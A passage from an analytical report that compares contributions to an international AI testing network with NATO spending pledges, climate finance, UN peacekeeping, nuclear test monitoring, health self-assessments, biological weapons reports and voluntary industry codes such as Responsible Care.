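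The best evidence of whether division of labour explains a small contribution would be the messages in which institutes agreed, before a joint exercise began, who would do what. Interviews can fill gaps, but a member that contributed little has good reason to remember its small role as an agreed one.

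## How far do pledges of money and troops get delivered elsewhere?

Telling those explanations apart takes years of data, which don't yet exist for the AI commitments but do for NATO's spending targets, climate finance and UN peacekeeping. In each case governments made numerical pledges, somebody tracked delivery, and people have disputed the counts ever since.

### NATO and the 2% guideline

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that members should spend 2% of GDP on defence. At the 2014 Wales summit, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, the leaders said only that they would "aim to move towards" 2% "within a decade" (quoted in Becker, 2017, *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing*). They also set a guideline of spending 20% of defence budgets on major equipment. Each ally spends the money on its own forces rather than paying it into a common fund.

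Each ally's defence ministry reports its spending under an agreed definition, and NATO publishes the results. The table counts the allies at or above 2% in the June 2025 figures (NATO, 2025), except in the last row, which uses the revised figures of July 2026. It omits Iceland, which has no armed forces.

| Year | Allies at 2% | Allies with armed forces | Spending by Europe and Canada, % of GDP |
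|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 27 | 1.40 |
| 2015 | 4 | 27 | 1.40 |
| 2016 | 4 | 27 | 1.41 |
| 2017 | 3 | 28 | 1.45 |
| 2018 | 5 | 28 | 1.48 |
| 2019 | 6 | 28 | 1.51 |
| 2020 | 8 | 29 | 1.69 |
| 2021 | 6 | 29 | 1.63 |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 | 1.63 |
| 2023 | 10 | 30 | 1.74 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 18 | 31 | 1.99 |
| 2025 | 28 | 31 | 2.3 |

In 2024, when the ten-year pledge period ended, 18 of 31 NATO allies (58%) had reached the guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence. Europe and Canada together spent 1.99% of their GDP, or 99.5% of the target, because the allies above 2%, chiefly Poland and Britain, nearly made up for those below it. The combined figure does not show how many allies met the target.

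A change in GDP can move a NATO ally above or below the target of spending 2% of GDP on defence, even if its effort stays the same. Lithuania spent 1.2% more on defence in real terms in 2021 than in 2020, but its spending fell from 2.05% to 1.95% of GDP as its economy recovered from the pandemic. A single large payment can also move an ally across the target. Bulgaria's share jumped from 1.45% to 3.14% in 2019, when it paid for American fighter jets, and fell to 1.59% a year later.

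Forecasts have also been higher than results. Shephard Media's *Majority of NATO countries will reach the 2% of the GDP mark* (2024) reported a NATO projection that 24 of the 32 members would meet the 2% guideline that year. That total seems to include Iceland, since the article names only eight members that would fall short. A year later the count was 18, because Albania, Bulgaria, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovakia had fallen below 2%.

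The same thing happened with the 2025 figures. In its annual report of March 2026, NATO said every ally had reported spending at least 2% of GDP on defence. *Nato allies struggle to meet defence spending targets before summit* (John, 2026) reports that NATO officials then queried the figures from the Czech Republic, Slovenia and Albania and asked for new ones. The corrected shares were 1.86%, 1.57% and 1.48% (Reuters, *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, 2026). Their estimates a year earlier had been 2.00%, 2.02% and 2.01%.

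Many other allies were in the same position as those three. Of the 30 allies with an estimate for 2025 in the June 2025 tables, 16 fell between 2.00% and 2.06%, including six at exactly 2.00%. Governments were evidently setting their budgets to reach 2% or choosing what to count so that they reached it, and probably doing both.

### What counts as defence spending

Besides weapons and soldiers' pay, NATO's definition of defence spending includes pensions for retired military and civilian staff, research that never produces equipment, and peacekeeping costs (NATO, 2026). It excludes civil defence and direct military aid to partner countries. It counts police and coast guards only in proportion to the officers who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad.

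Britain met NATO's minimum of 2% of GDP by counting more of its spending as defence. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting the goalposts?* (2016) found that spending forecast for 2015/16 was £36.8 billion, or 1.97% of GDP, under the government's old criteria. Adding items such as parts of the government's cybersecurity spending and of a fund for conflict and stability raised the forecast to £39 billion, or 2.08%. A NATO official told the committee that Britain was "perfectly entitled" to count these items. The committee agreed that the changes were within the rules, but concluded that Britain would have missed the minimum without them. About £2.2 billion of the apparent contribution was therefore relabelled spending rather than new money, although Britain had kept its promise as NATO defined it.

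SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending using its own definition, found that only 23 NATO members reached 2% of GDP in 2025, according to the Czech news site natoaktual.cz. NATO's revised figures give 28.

The pledge that replaced NATO's Wales guideline is easier to meet by relabelling existing spending. At The Hague in 2025, the allies promised to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence, under the existing definition, and up to 1.5% for wider security, such as protecting infrastructure and networks. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) notes that Spain obtained an exemption. Allies must now submit annual plans showing how they will reach 3.5%, which the Wales text did not require.

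Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* (2026) points out that the leaders listed broad categories for the 1.5% without settling what belongs in them. The 1.5% comes to about $390 billion a year for the allies other than the United States. Italy considered counting a long-planned bridge to Sicily toward the 1.5%, and John reported that police and other domestic security spending would supply most of Italy's increase for 2026. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expects 17 allies to reach the 1.5% in 2026, nine years early, but only five to reach the 3.5%, so the vaguer target seems much easier to meet.

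The American contribution also looks different depending on the measure. Based on figures in *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, the United States will supply about 57% of NATO's defence spending in 2026. It has about 53% of the alliance's GDP, so its burden index is 1.1. Members also fund a small shared NATO budget, about €4.6 billion in 2025, by a formula based on national income. The United States pays 14.9% of that budget, for an index of about 0.3.

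### The pledge or the war?

European allies and Canada raised their defence spending by 33% in real terms from 2014 to 2022, and by an estimated 54% from 2022 to 2025, according to CSIS. That is about 3.6% a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and 15% a year after it. Part of the later rise came from Finland and Sweden joining the alliance. In the June 2025 tables, total spending grew by 50% over those three years with the two countries included and by 44% without them.

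If the earlier trend had continued, Europe and Canada would have spent about $414 billion in 2025 (in 2021 prices). Their estimated spending, excluding the newcomers, was $534 billion. The earlier trend would therefore have produced a little over half of the $256 billion that these allies had added to their yearly spending since 2014.

The pledge may not account for all of the earlier growth, some of which may have been a response to Russia's annexation of Crimea before the Wales summit. Pressure from President Trump, as well as the war, may explain some of the later growth. Much of it came in 2025, the war's fourth year, when he was pressing the allies hard to spend more. Belgium, Canada and Spain, all below 1.5% the year before, reached 2% that year on the estimates.

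A better test needs countries that faced the same threat without making the pledge. Becker (2024), in *Pledge and Forget?*, compared Denmark and Norway, which were in NATO, with Finland and Sweden, which then were not. He concluded that the pledge had raised spending, especially on equipment, because NATO lets allies influence one another's defence plans in public and in private. A rough version of the comparison is possible with NATO's own tables:

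| Country | Real change, 2014 to 2020 | Real change, 2014 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark (ally) | +32% | +33% |
| Norway (ally) | +36% | +20% |
| Finland (not yet an ally) | +12% | +6% |
| Sweden (not yet an ally) | +14% | +56% |

Up to 2020 the two allies pulled well ahead, which fits Becker's conclusion. The pattern breaks in 2021, when Sweden raised its spending by 37% without having pledged anything. Norway's fall that year is partly due to price adjustment, since its spending in kroner rose. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and Becker also used a breakdown of spending across NATO and EU members.

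Other studies give more weight to Russia. Haesebrouck (2022), in *NATO Burden Sharing after the Wales Summit*, examined which combinations of conditions explain why some allies spent more in the first five years. The Russian threat was the most important incentive, but tight budgets kept some threatened allies from responding in proportion. Becker, Poast and Haesebrouck (2025), in *Setting targets*, found that an ally's vulnerability and the cost of reaching the target affected both how early it agreed to the pledge and how far it complied. This is the same screening problem as in the treaty debates, since the allies that complied most tended to be those with the most reason to spend anyway.

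The allies probably decided how much to spend, and when, mostly in response to Russia, but the pledge explains why they aimed for 2.0%. Without it, so many governments with different neighbours and budgets would have had no obvious reason to reach that figure in the same year.

### Climate finance and the $100 billion

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. They later extended the promise to 2025. The money could come from public or private sources, and the countries never agreed how to divide the total among themselves, so no government could individually fail to meet the promise. ODI, a British think tank, has calculated each country's share from its income, population and past emissions, and the United States falls far short of its share.

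The OECD, whose members include most of the donors, keeps the official count of climate finance for developing countries. It adds up what governments report, the share of development bank lending that it attributes to rich countries, export credits, and the private investment that public money has attracted. The total was $52 billion in 2013, $80 billion in 2018 and $83 billion in 2020, which was 83% of the $100 billion pledged for that year. It first passed $100 billion in 2022, at $116 billion, and governments reported nearly $137 billion for 2024.

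Oxfam estimated the real value of 2022 climate finance at only $28–35 billion. It excludes private investment, counts only the borrower's savings from below-market loans, and discounts projects that are only partly about climate. If a government lends $100 million and the borrower saves $25 million compared with a commercial loan, the OECD counts $100 million and Oxfam about $25 million.

The 2022 figures show how this produces the gap. Loans made up about 69% of the public money and grants about 28%. The calculation below uses two illustrative assumptions, that each loan is worth a quarter of its face value and that a quarter of what remains had little to do with climate.

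| Step | Amount removed ($bn) | Amount left ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| OECD total for 2022 | – | 115.9 |
| Remove private investment and export credits | 24.3 | 91.6 |
| Count loans at a quarter of face value; leave out equity | 50.1 | 41.5 |
| Remove a quarter for overstated climate content | 10.4 | 31.1 |

The result falls within Oxfam's range, and the treatment of loans accounts for more than half of the difference. The climate content is overstated because of how donors label their aid. If a road project includes some flood protection, one government may report 40% of the cost as climate finance and another all of it.

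Neither total deducts money that donors moved from other aid budgets, which is the separate question that CARE's estimates addressed.

The OECD's practice of counting loans at face value is defensible, because the Copenhagen text committed donors to "mobilise" money from many sources, not only grants, and the full amount of a loan can go towards building a solar plant. But the borrower has to repay the loan, so its face value greatly overstates what the lender gave up. Oxfam's figure is therefore the better measure of a donor's effort, while the OECD's is the better measure of how much investment took place.

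Development banks provided much of the increase that met the target. Their lending, as attributed to rich countries, grew by about $12 billion between 2021 and 2022, out of a total increase of $26 billion. Embarrassment may also have helped. In a plan published before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, Canada and Germany admitted the delay and said they expected donors to reach the target in 2023. Donors reached it in 2022. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries "taking the lead", but again did not set each country's share.

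### UN peacekeeping dues and troops

The UN funds peacekeeping through assessed contributions, which members must pay according to a formula. The formula is based on national income, with a discount for poorer countries and a premium for the five permanent members of the Security Council. For 2025–2027, the United States owes about 26% and China about 24%.

The UN secretariat knows exactly what each member owes, which leaves little room to argue about definitions, but members still don't pay in full or on time. By October 2025 the United States owed more than $2.8 billion for peacekeeping, about half the annual budget for all missions. That month, UN officials announced they would send home about a quarter of peacekeeping soldiers and police, or 13,000 to 14,000 people, for lack of money.

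Part of the American debt comes from a dispute over the formula. A 1994 law caps the American payment at 25%, and in years when Congress doesn't waive the cap, the UN records the difference as arrears. The American government could argue that it pays what it agreed to, and the UN could reply that no member may set its own rate.

Late payment also shifts the burden onto other members. The UN reimburses governments a little over $1,400 a month for each soldier they send, but it pays them late when cash is short. Nepal, Bangladesh and Rwanda, which are among the largest suppliers of troops, then in effect lend money to the UN, whose biggest debtor is the United States.

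Troops work differently, because no UN member has to send any. At a summit that President Obama hosted in September 2015, about 50 countries offered more than 40,000 additional soldiers and police, as well as helicopters, engineers and field hospitals. The UN had over 100,000 uniformed peacekeepers at the time and little more than 50,000 ten years later.

Demand for peacekeepers had fallen sharply, so undeployed pledges don't necessarily mean that the governments broke their word. Missions in Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia, Darfur and Mali closed, and the Security Council opened no large new ones. The UN also had more offers of infantry than it could use, but too few helicopters. Its register of pledged units therefore has several levels, from a bare offer to a unit that UN staff have inspected and that could deploy within 60 days. Units at the higher levels are better evidence of a real contribution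 than the headline total from the summit, even if they never deploy.

Pressure has sometimes got UN members to pay their dues. A member that owes two years' contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, and in 1999 the American government agreed to pay $926 million of its arrears in return for reforms that included a lower rate for its contributions. Whether a government supplies troops depends more on what it gets in return, such as reimbursement, training and diplomatic standing.

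### What could carry over to AI testing

Contributions to AI testing have no common unit comparable to a percentage of GDP or a dollar of climate finance. They can include a month of an engineer's time, a grant of computing power, a Kiswahili translation or a week's access to an unreleased model. Converting them all to money would raise the same dispute as counting climate loans at face value. A government that lends time on a computer it would otherwise leave idle gives up much less than the market price, while the institute that uses it may get the full benefit. A register could list both values or record only the hours.

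NATO's experience is a reason to agree on definitions before setting a target. Its common definition let its officials challenge three governments' figures and publish lower ones, but nobody can do that yet for the 1.5% target. If the Network adopted a target for testing staff, some members would probably meet it by reclassifying people who already worked on cybersecurity or standards.

Spending as a percentage of GDP also measures only inputs. The allies partly addressed this with the 20% guideline for equipment, and the average share of their budgets spent on equipment rose from 13% in 2014 to nearly 32% in 2025. An AI network could similarly count the tests each member ran or designed, as well as its budget.

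The UN makes a useful distinction between what a member offered, what the group asked for and what the group used. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in the joint exercises, and it is unclear from the published reports whether either offered to do any. If the Network kept a list of offers, readers could tell an unused offer from no offer at all.

In AI safety, too, it is hard to separate the effect of a pledge from the effect of a shock. Britain announced an extra £120 million for AI security in October 2026, a few months after AI agents had broken into real organisations. Even a perfect record of British spending would not show how much of that money was due to the government's summit commitments and how much to the summer's attacks.

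## How much do members of other monitoring networks contribute?

Defence budgets and climate loans are only loosely comparable to a joint AI test. Some older networks are a closer match because their members supply instrument readings, scores for their own health systems, reports on their laboratories or virus samples. As in the Network's joint exercises, one member may pay for the work while another runs it and a third analyses the results.

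### Nuclear test monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network anyway. Seismic stations record shockwaves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026).

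The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table uses the end-of-year figures in the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A certified facility has met the organisation's technical standards.

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | 110 | 92% |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | 100% |
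| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | 91% |
| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| Total | 337 | 307 | 91% |

The last few facilities are taking the longest. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* announced the 300th certification in 2019 and described the remaining facilities as the hardest, logistically and politically. Only seven more were certified in the next six years, although CTBTO (2025) reported that political agreements had brought progress in countries where there had been little or none.

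The CTBTO's secretariat installs stations and replaces worn-out equipment, and local operators run them. In 2025 it maintained or gave technical support to more than 130 stations. Host governments are supposed to sign an agreement that, among other things, exempts the equipment from taxes and customs duties, but only 50 of the 89 have done so, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. Most hosts therefore supply a site without an agreement in force. The United States, China and Russia even host stations for a treaty they haven't ratified. Counting signatures would understate what these countries contribute, but it probably overstates what countries contribute under the AI declarations.

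The common budget pays to run most of the stations, but host countries have to pay for their own auxiliary seismic stations, which supply extra data on request. This has been a "significant challenge" for developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. In 2025 the secretariat had to stabilise stations in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka, and two Indonesian stations came back into operation. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for such work.

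The table does not show this problem. Auxiliary stations have a slightly higher certification rate than primary ones, but a certificate only means that a station met the standard when it was inspected, and the host may not have maintained it since. In 2025 the secretariat made 18 urgent purchases for stations that were out of action or close to it, including some in wealthy countries such as Australia, Canada and Japan.

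### Who pays for the stations and who uses the data

Members' assessed contributions made up most of the 2025 budget of $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. By the end of that year the organisation had collected about 84% of the money due, down from about 94% a year earlier. Only 104 of the 187 signatories (56%) had paid in full. The share of money collected was higher than the share of states that had paid in full because rich countries owe most of the money. Dozens of small states can therefore fall behind with little effect on the total, but a single large state that does so can leave a serious gap.

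By 23 August 2026, 95 signatories had paid that year's dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, had paid part, according to CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The other 65, including the United States, were on neither list, though some will presumably pay later in the year. Of the nine countries in the AI testing Network, all but the United States had paid in full, including Kenya.

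In an earlier shortfall, the United States built up $38 million in unpaid dues and lost its vote in 2007, and officials feared that other countries would start withholding their dues (The Washington Times, 2007). But the United States also contributes in kind. It supplied the basis for a new system that tracks the condition of the stations, and its national data centre provided an analysis program that experts in 25 countries have tried out. A burden index based only on dues would leave out these contributions.

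Data from the stations go to a centre in Vienna, where 103 of the organisation's 325 staff work. They process the readings and send the raw data and the results to the signatories, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. A government without trained analysts can't do much with the data, so since 2022 the secretariat has helped 17 states to set up or revive a national data centre. Twenty-two states also have agreements to receive the data for tsunami warnings.

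Members sometimes withdraw an offer. In February 2025 Sri Lanka said that it could not host the organisation's next large inspection exercise, the first since 2014. Because Namibia had offered to host in 2022, the secretariat could check that its proposal was still workable and move the exercise there, with a delay to 2026.

### Health scores from inside and outside

Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries must be able to detect and contain outbreaks that could spread across borders. Each government builds, runs and pays for its own laboratories and disease surveillance, although some get help from donors. Every country must score its own capacities once a year, and it can also invite a team of outside experts to score them, ideally every four to five years (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*).

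*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scores in every case from 2016 to 2023 in which a country had completed both assessments in the same year. There were 108 such pairs of assessments, from 93 countries. Matching the indicators that measured the same thing, such as laboratory testing or risk communication, produced 1,445 pairs of scores on a scale up to 100.

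On average, countries scored themselves 13.2 points higher than the outsiders did (95% confidence interval 10.3 to 16.0). The scale has five levels of 20 points each, so the gap is equivalent to countries placing themselves one level higher than the outsiders did on two of every three indicators. The gap was 11 points in high-income countries and about the same in low-income ones, so weak statistics in poor countries don't fully explain it.

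Several explanations involve no dishonesty. An official may give full credit for a capacity that exists on paper, while a visiting team wants evidence that it works. The official who fills in the form may not know what happens in the provinces or in other ministries. In the early years, the two questionnaires described the levels differently, and the self-assessment didn't yet use the five-level scale. Disagreement was greatest for scores between 40 and 80, where the descriptions leave the most room for interpretation.

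Honest confusion alone would raise some scores and lower others, but self-scores were significantly higher on 25 of the 29 indicators. They were biased upwards, whether by a wish to look good or by a habit of counting plans as achievements. We can't distinguish between these two causes using the scores alone.

The gap shrank from 20 points in 2016–17 to 8 in 2018–20 and 6 in 2022–23, as the World Health Organization (WHO) rewrote both questionnaires. Clearer definitions probably explain much of the decline. But the later groups were smaller and contained different countries, and a government that expects inspectors that year may score itself more strictly. Bishowkarma and the other researchers all work for the WHO, which has an interest in finding that its revisions succeeded.

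Self-scores are still useful for comparing countries. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between self-scores and outside scores, so countries that rate themselves highly tend to get higher outside ratings. Outside scores are also imperfect. Neither set was clearly associated with how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic, although many other factors affected those outcomes.

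### Biological Weapons Convention reports

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. It has no inspectors and no body like the CTBTO. Its Implementation Support Unit, which members fund, grew from three people to four in 2022, according to the unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

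Since 1987, members have exchanged yearly reports meant to reduce suspicion. The reports cover high-risk laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Each government writes and pays for its own. Members disagree about whether filing is required or only encouraged.

In 2024, a record 113 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 187 members at the time (60%) filed a report. The share didn't pass one half until 2021 (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, 2024). But in an August 2025 briefing, the head of the convention's support unit said that only 63 members (33%) had filed in each of the previous six years, 67 (35%) had met that year's April deadline, and 35 had never filed (machine transcript, United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025).

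That last figure was 62 in 2020. The improvement followed 55 training sessions for members that had asked for help, which suggests that many had lacked the capacity to file. In a survey of around 60 national officials at a 2024 workshop, about half said they needed at least some guidance. Some countries' officials also have no legal power to get the information from other ministries. Donations paid for most of the training, and the head of the unit warned that the gains could be reversed if the donations stopped.

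The quality of the reports is harder to judge than their number. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, mostly from national delegations, and describe long-standing doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. Governments can tick "nothing to declare" for any form on the cover page. By Shearer and colleagues' count, only 31 of the 104 members that filed in 2023 let the public read their reports. The support unit counts the reports and passes them on but has no mandate to analyse their contents.

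Governments can read all of each other's reports, but in the workshop survey only 7% of the officials did so regularly, while 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. A third of governments spend more than two weeks on their report, and they may reasonably ask who benefits from it.

Regular filing doesn't prove that a country's reports are honest. The Russian delegate told the same meeting that his country had taken part every year since 1987. That year the Soviet Union was running a large secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

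Attempts to raise the filing rate can make the reports less useful. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) notes that simpler forms would take less effort but might contain less useful information, while more demanding ones might reduce the number of reports. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach, in which a new participant starts with the forms it can manage. This is sensible help for a small ministry, but a partial report then counts the same as a full one, so it would be fairer to count completed forms.

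Members have been negotiating changes since 2023. Switzerland wants the support unit to report on the contents of the filings, and Russia wants governments to declare military biological work they do abroad. By August 2026 the working group had provisionally agreed about 90% of its draft report, and its last scheduled session is on 7–11 December (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). The group decides by consensus, so one objection can block the whole text.

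### Influenza viruses and Indonesia's refusal

The WHO's influenza network, which dates from 1952, includes about 150 national laboratories in some 130 countries. Governments pay for their own laboratories, which collect samples from patients and send a selection of viruses to a few larger centres in cities such as Atlanta, London, Melbourne, Tokyo and Beijing. Scientists there analyse the viruses, and twice a year the WHO uses the results to recommend strains for flu vaccines.

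Some laboratories send hundreds of viruses a year and others send few or none. A low number can mean that a government is reluctant, that nobody will pay for refrigerated couriers, or just that the country had a mild season.

Around the start of 2007, Indonesia, which had one of the highest death tolls from H5N1 bird flu, openly refused to keep sending samples of the virus. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that Indonesians might be unable to get it in a pandemic. Critics replied that withholding the virus put everyone at risk, including Indonesians. The critics had a point, but so did Indonesia, which had been supplying something valuable with no authority over its use and no claim on the product.

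WHO members took four years to settle the dispute, with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under the framework, laboratories share viruses with pandemic potential under a standard contract, and manufacturers that receive them must promise something in return, such as reserving part of their pandemic vaccine output for the WHO. Companies that use the network together also pay it about $28 million a year, which is half its estimated running costs. The framework doesn't cover seasonal flu, and it is weaker when a company can work from a published genetic sequence instead of the physical virus.

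Kenya's position in the July 2025 AI exercise was a little like Indonesia's, since it supplied fraud tasks that Singapore then ran.

### What separates the stronger systems

| System | Who does the work | Who pays | Who analyses the results | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test monitoring | Secretariat builds; local operators run | All members by formula; hosts for auxiliary stations | Centre in Vienna, then each government | 91% of facilities certified; 84% of 2025 dues collected |
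| Health self-scores | Each government | Each government | WHO; outside teams by invitation | 184 of 196 countries (94%) in 2021 |
| Biological weapons reports | Each government | Each government | No central body | 60% of members in 2024 |
| Influenza network | National laboratories | Governments, plus companies since 2011 | A few larger centres | About 150 laboratories, with uneven sharing |

The percentages measure different kinds of contribution, so they can't be used to rank the networks. Filling in a health questionnaire, for example, costs far less than running a station in Antarctica.

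The test-ban treaty lists the location of every station that host countries should supply, so a missing one is obvious. Its secretariat also has the money to send an engineer, buy a part or train an operator. The biological weapons treaty has a support staff of four, who can send a reminder and, if a donor pays, run a workshop.

Contributors to nuclear monitoring and the influenza network also get back something they would struggle to produce alone, such as a worldwide picture of explosions or an up-to-date vaccine. Contributors to the biological weapons reports get very little back, because hardly anyone turns the 113 separate documents into something a government could use. The health scores show that a legal duty and a simple online form can get almost everyone to report, and how generous those reports can be until somebody else checks them.

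Four cases can't establish which of these differences matters most. Many governments wanted seismic data for other purposes, and the nuclear powers had strong reasons to watch each other, so some of the contribution would probably have come without the treaty.

### Where the likeness to AI testing fails

A count of certified AI tests would go out of date much faster than the CTBTO's count of certified stations. Nuclear explosions still shake the ground as they did in 1996, so an old seismometer is useful as long as someone maintains it. A test for AI models can lose its value in a year or two, as the easy benchmarks in the Network's first pilot suggest. An AI network therefore has to keep replacing its tests, and a member that helped write one good test in 2024 may be contributing nothing now.

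A bigger difference is that a company can keep an unreleased model entirely to itself. No government can stop a bomb's shockwave from crossing its border, and a virus eventually reaches patients in other countries. The most capable unreleased models belong to a handful of firms, mostly American. Like Indonesia in 2007, a developer holds what everyone else needs to examine. But Indonesia wanted vaccines in return, and the Network has little to offer a company that can already hire its own testers.

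The CTBTO can send the same raw data to all 187 signatories, whereas an institute that tests an unreleased model usually can't share its results so widely.

Open-weight models are the exception, because several members can independently test the same model and compare results, much as two seismic stations record the same explosion.

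## Do voluntary industry programmes change what members do?

Companies in other industries signed voluntary codes long before AI developers did. In some of these industries, the law requires members and non-members to report the same data, so researchers can check whether firms that join improve more than similar firms that stay out. These comparisons still face the selection problem that complicates studies of treaties.

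### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so each firm set its own targets, as the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds. Firms also scored their own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

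In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme with the US government's register of toxic releases. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of member firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level they estimated to be normal for its size and sector.

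The firms that joined were larger and better known than those that didn't, and dirtier than other firms in their sectors. After the programme started, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. Members also improved more slowly on the measure that compared each firm with its sector, but that gap lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. They therefore had little confidence that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but were more confident that it hadn't sped it up.

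Comparing members with non-members could hide a real benefit of Responsible Care. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in this period. If the programme drew activists' and regulators' attention to non-members, it may have pushed them to improve too, which would make the programme look less effective in the comparison.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection differently, using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not affect its pollution in any other way. They estimated from data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

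*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and concluded that Responsible Care had made accidents less likely. A firm probably has more reason to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its workers, than to reduce emissions that mostly affect other people. The result depends on the assumption that regulatory pressure over pollution leads firms to join but doesn't affect accidents directly. That may not hold if a firm under such pressure also replaces old equipment.

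### What outside certification added

In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. Every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. The auditors visit the headquarters and a sample of plants to check that the company has a system for setting goals and tracking progress, but they do not check whether emissions have fallen.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, though accidents are so rare that the study could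 have missed a modest effect.

These results matter because a more hopeful one is still in circulation. A 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado reported that members' emissions fell relative to other plants' after certification. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, cited the draft as evidence that outside monitoring changes behaviour, but the draft's published version does not support that claim. The draft also reported that government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so the audits may have added little.

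Some later findings are more favourable. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Andrew King, Tuck School of Business) reports that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce their toxic waste. The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one member did less damage to other chemical firms. That gave members a reason to keep the programme even if it did not reduce emissions.

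### Early and late joiners in the Climate Challenge

In the early 1990s the Clinton administration was considering tradable permits for greenhouse gas emissions. Electricity companies wanted to avoid them, so their trade associations and the US Department of Energy set up the Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000. Companies chose their own targets and reported their progress every year. They faced no penalty for missing a target and could leave at any time.

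Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then used these probabilities to explain how much carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of electricity.

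Members as a whole did no better than non-members. Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than non-members, while late joiners did not differ significantly from them. Early joiners were more visible, faced more political pressure in their states and were more likely to belong to the main trade association. They had also spent more on pollution controls before the programme began, whereas late joiners had spent less than non-members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that some late joiners thought the programme could succeed without them. In October 1996 the Department of Energy had announced that members' promises already amounted to almost half of the cuts the US had pledged in 1992.

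The finding that early joiners lowered their emission rates is more credible than the size of the reduction. In the worked example, joining early lowers a utility's emission rate from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of 70%, but the text gives the decrease as 14.1%. A fall of 70% in four years would mean replacing most of a typical utility's power stations. The model also leaves out each utility's emission rate before 1995, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start.

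### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. A chief executive signs a letter of support, and the company then files a yearly progress report, which the Compact does not verify. Its founders expected firms to improve by learning from one another.

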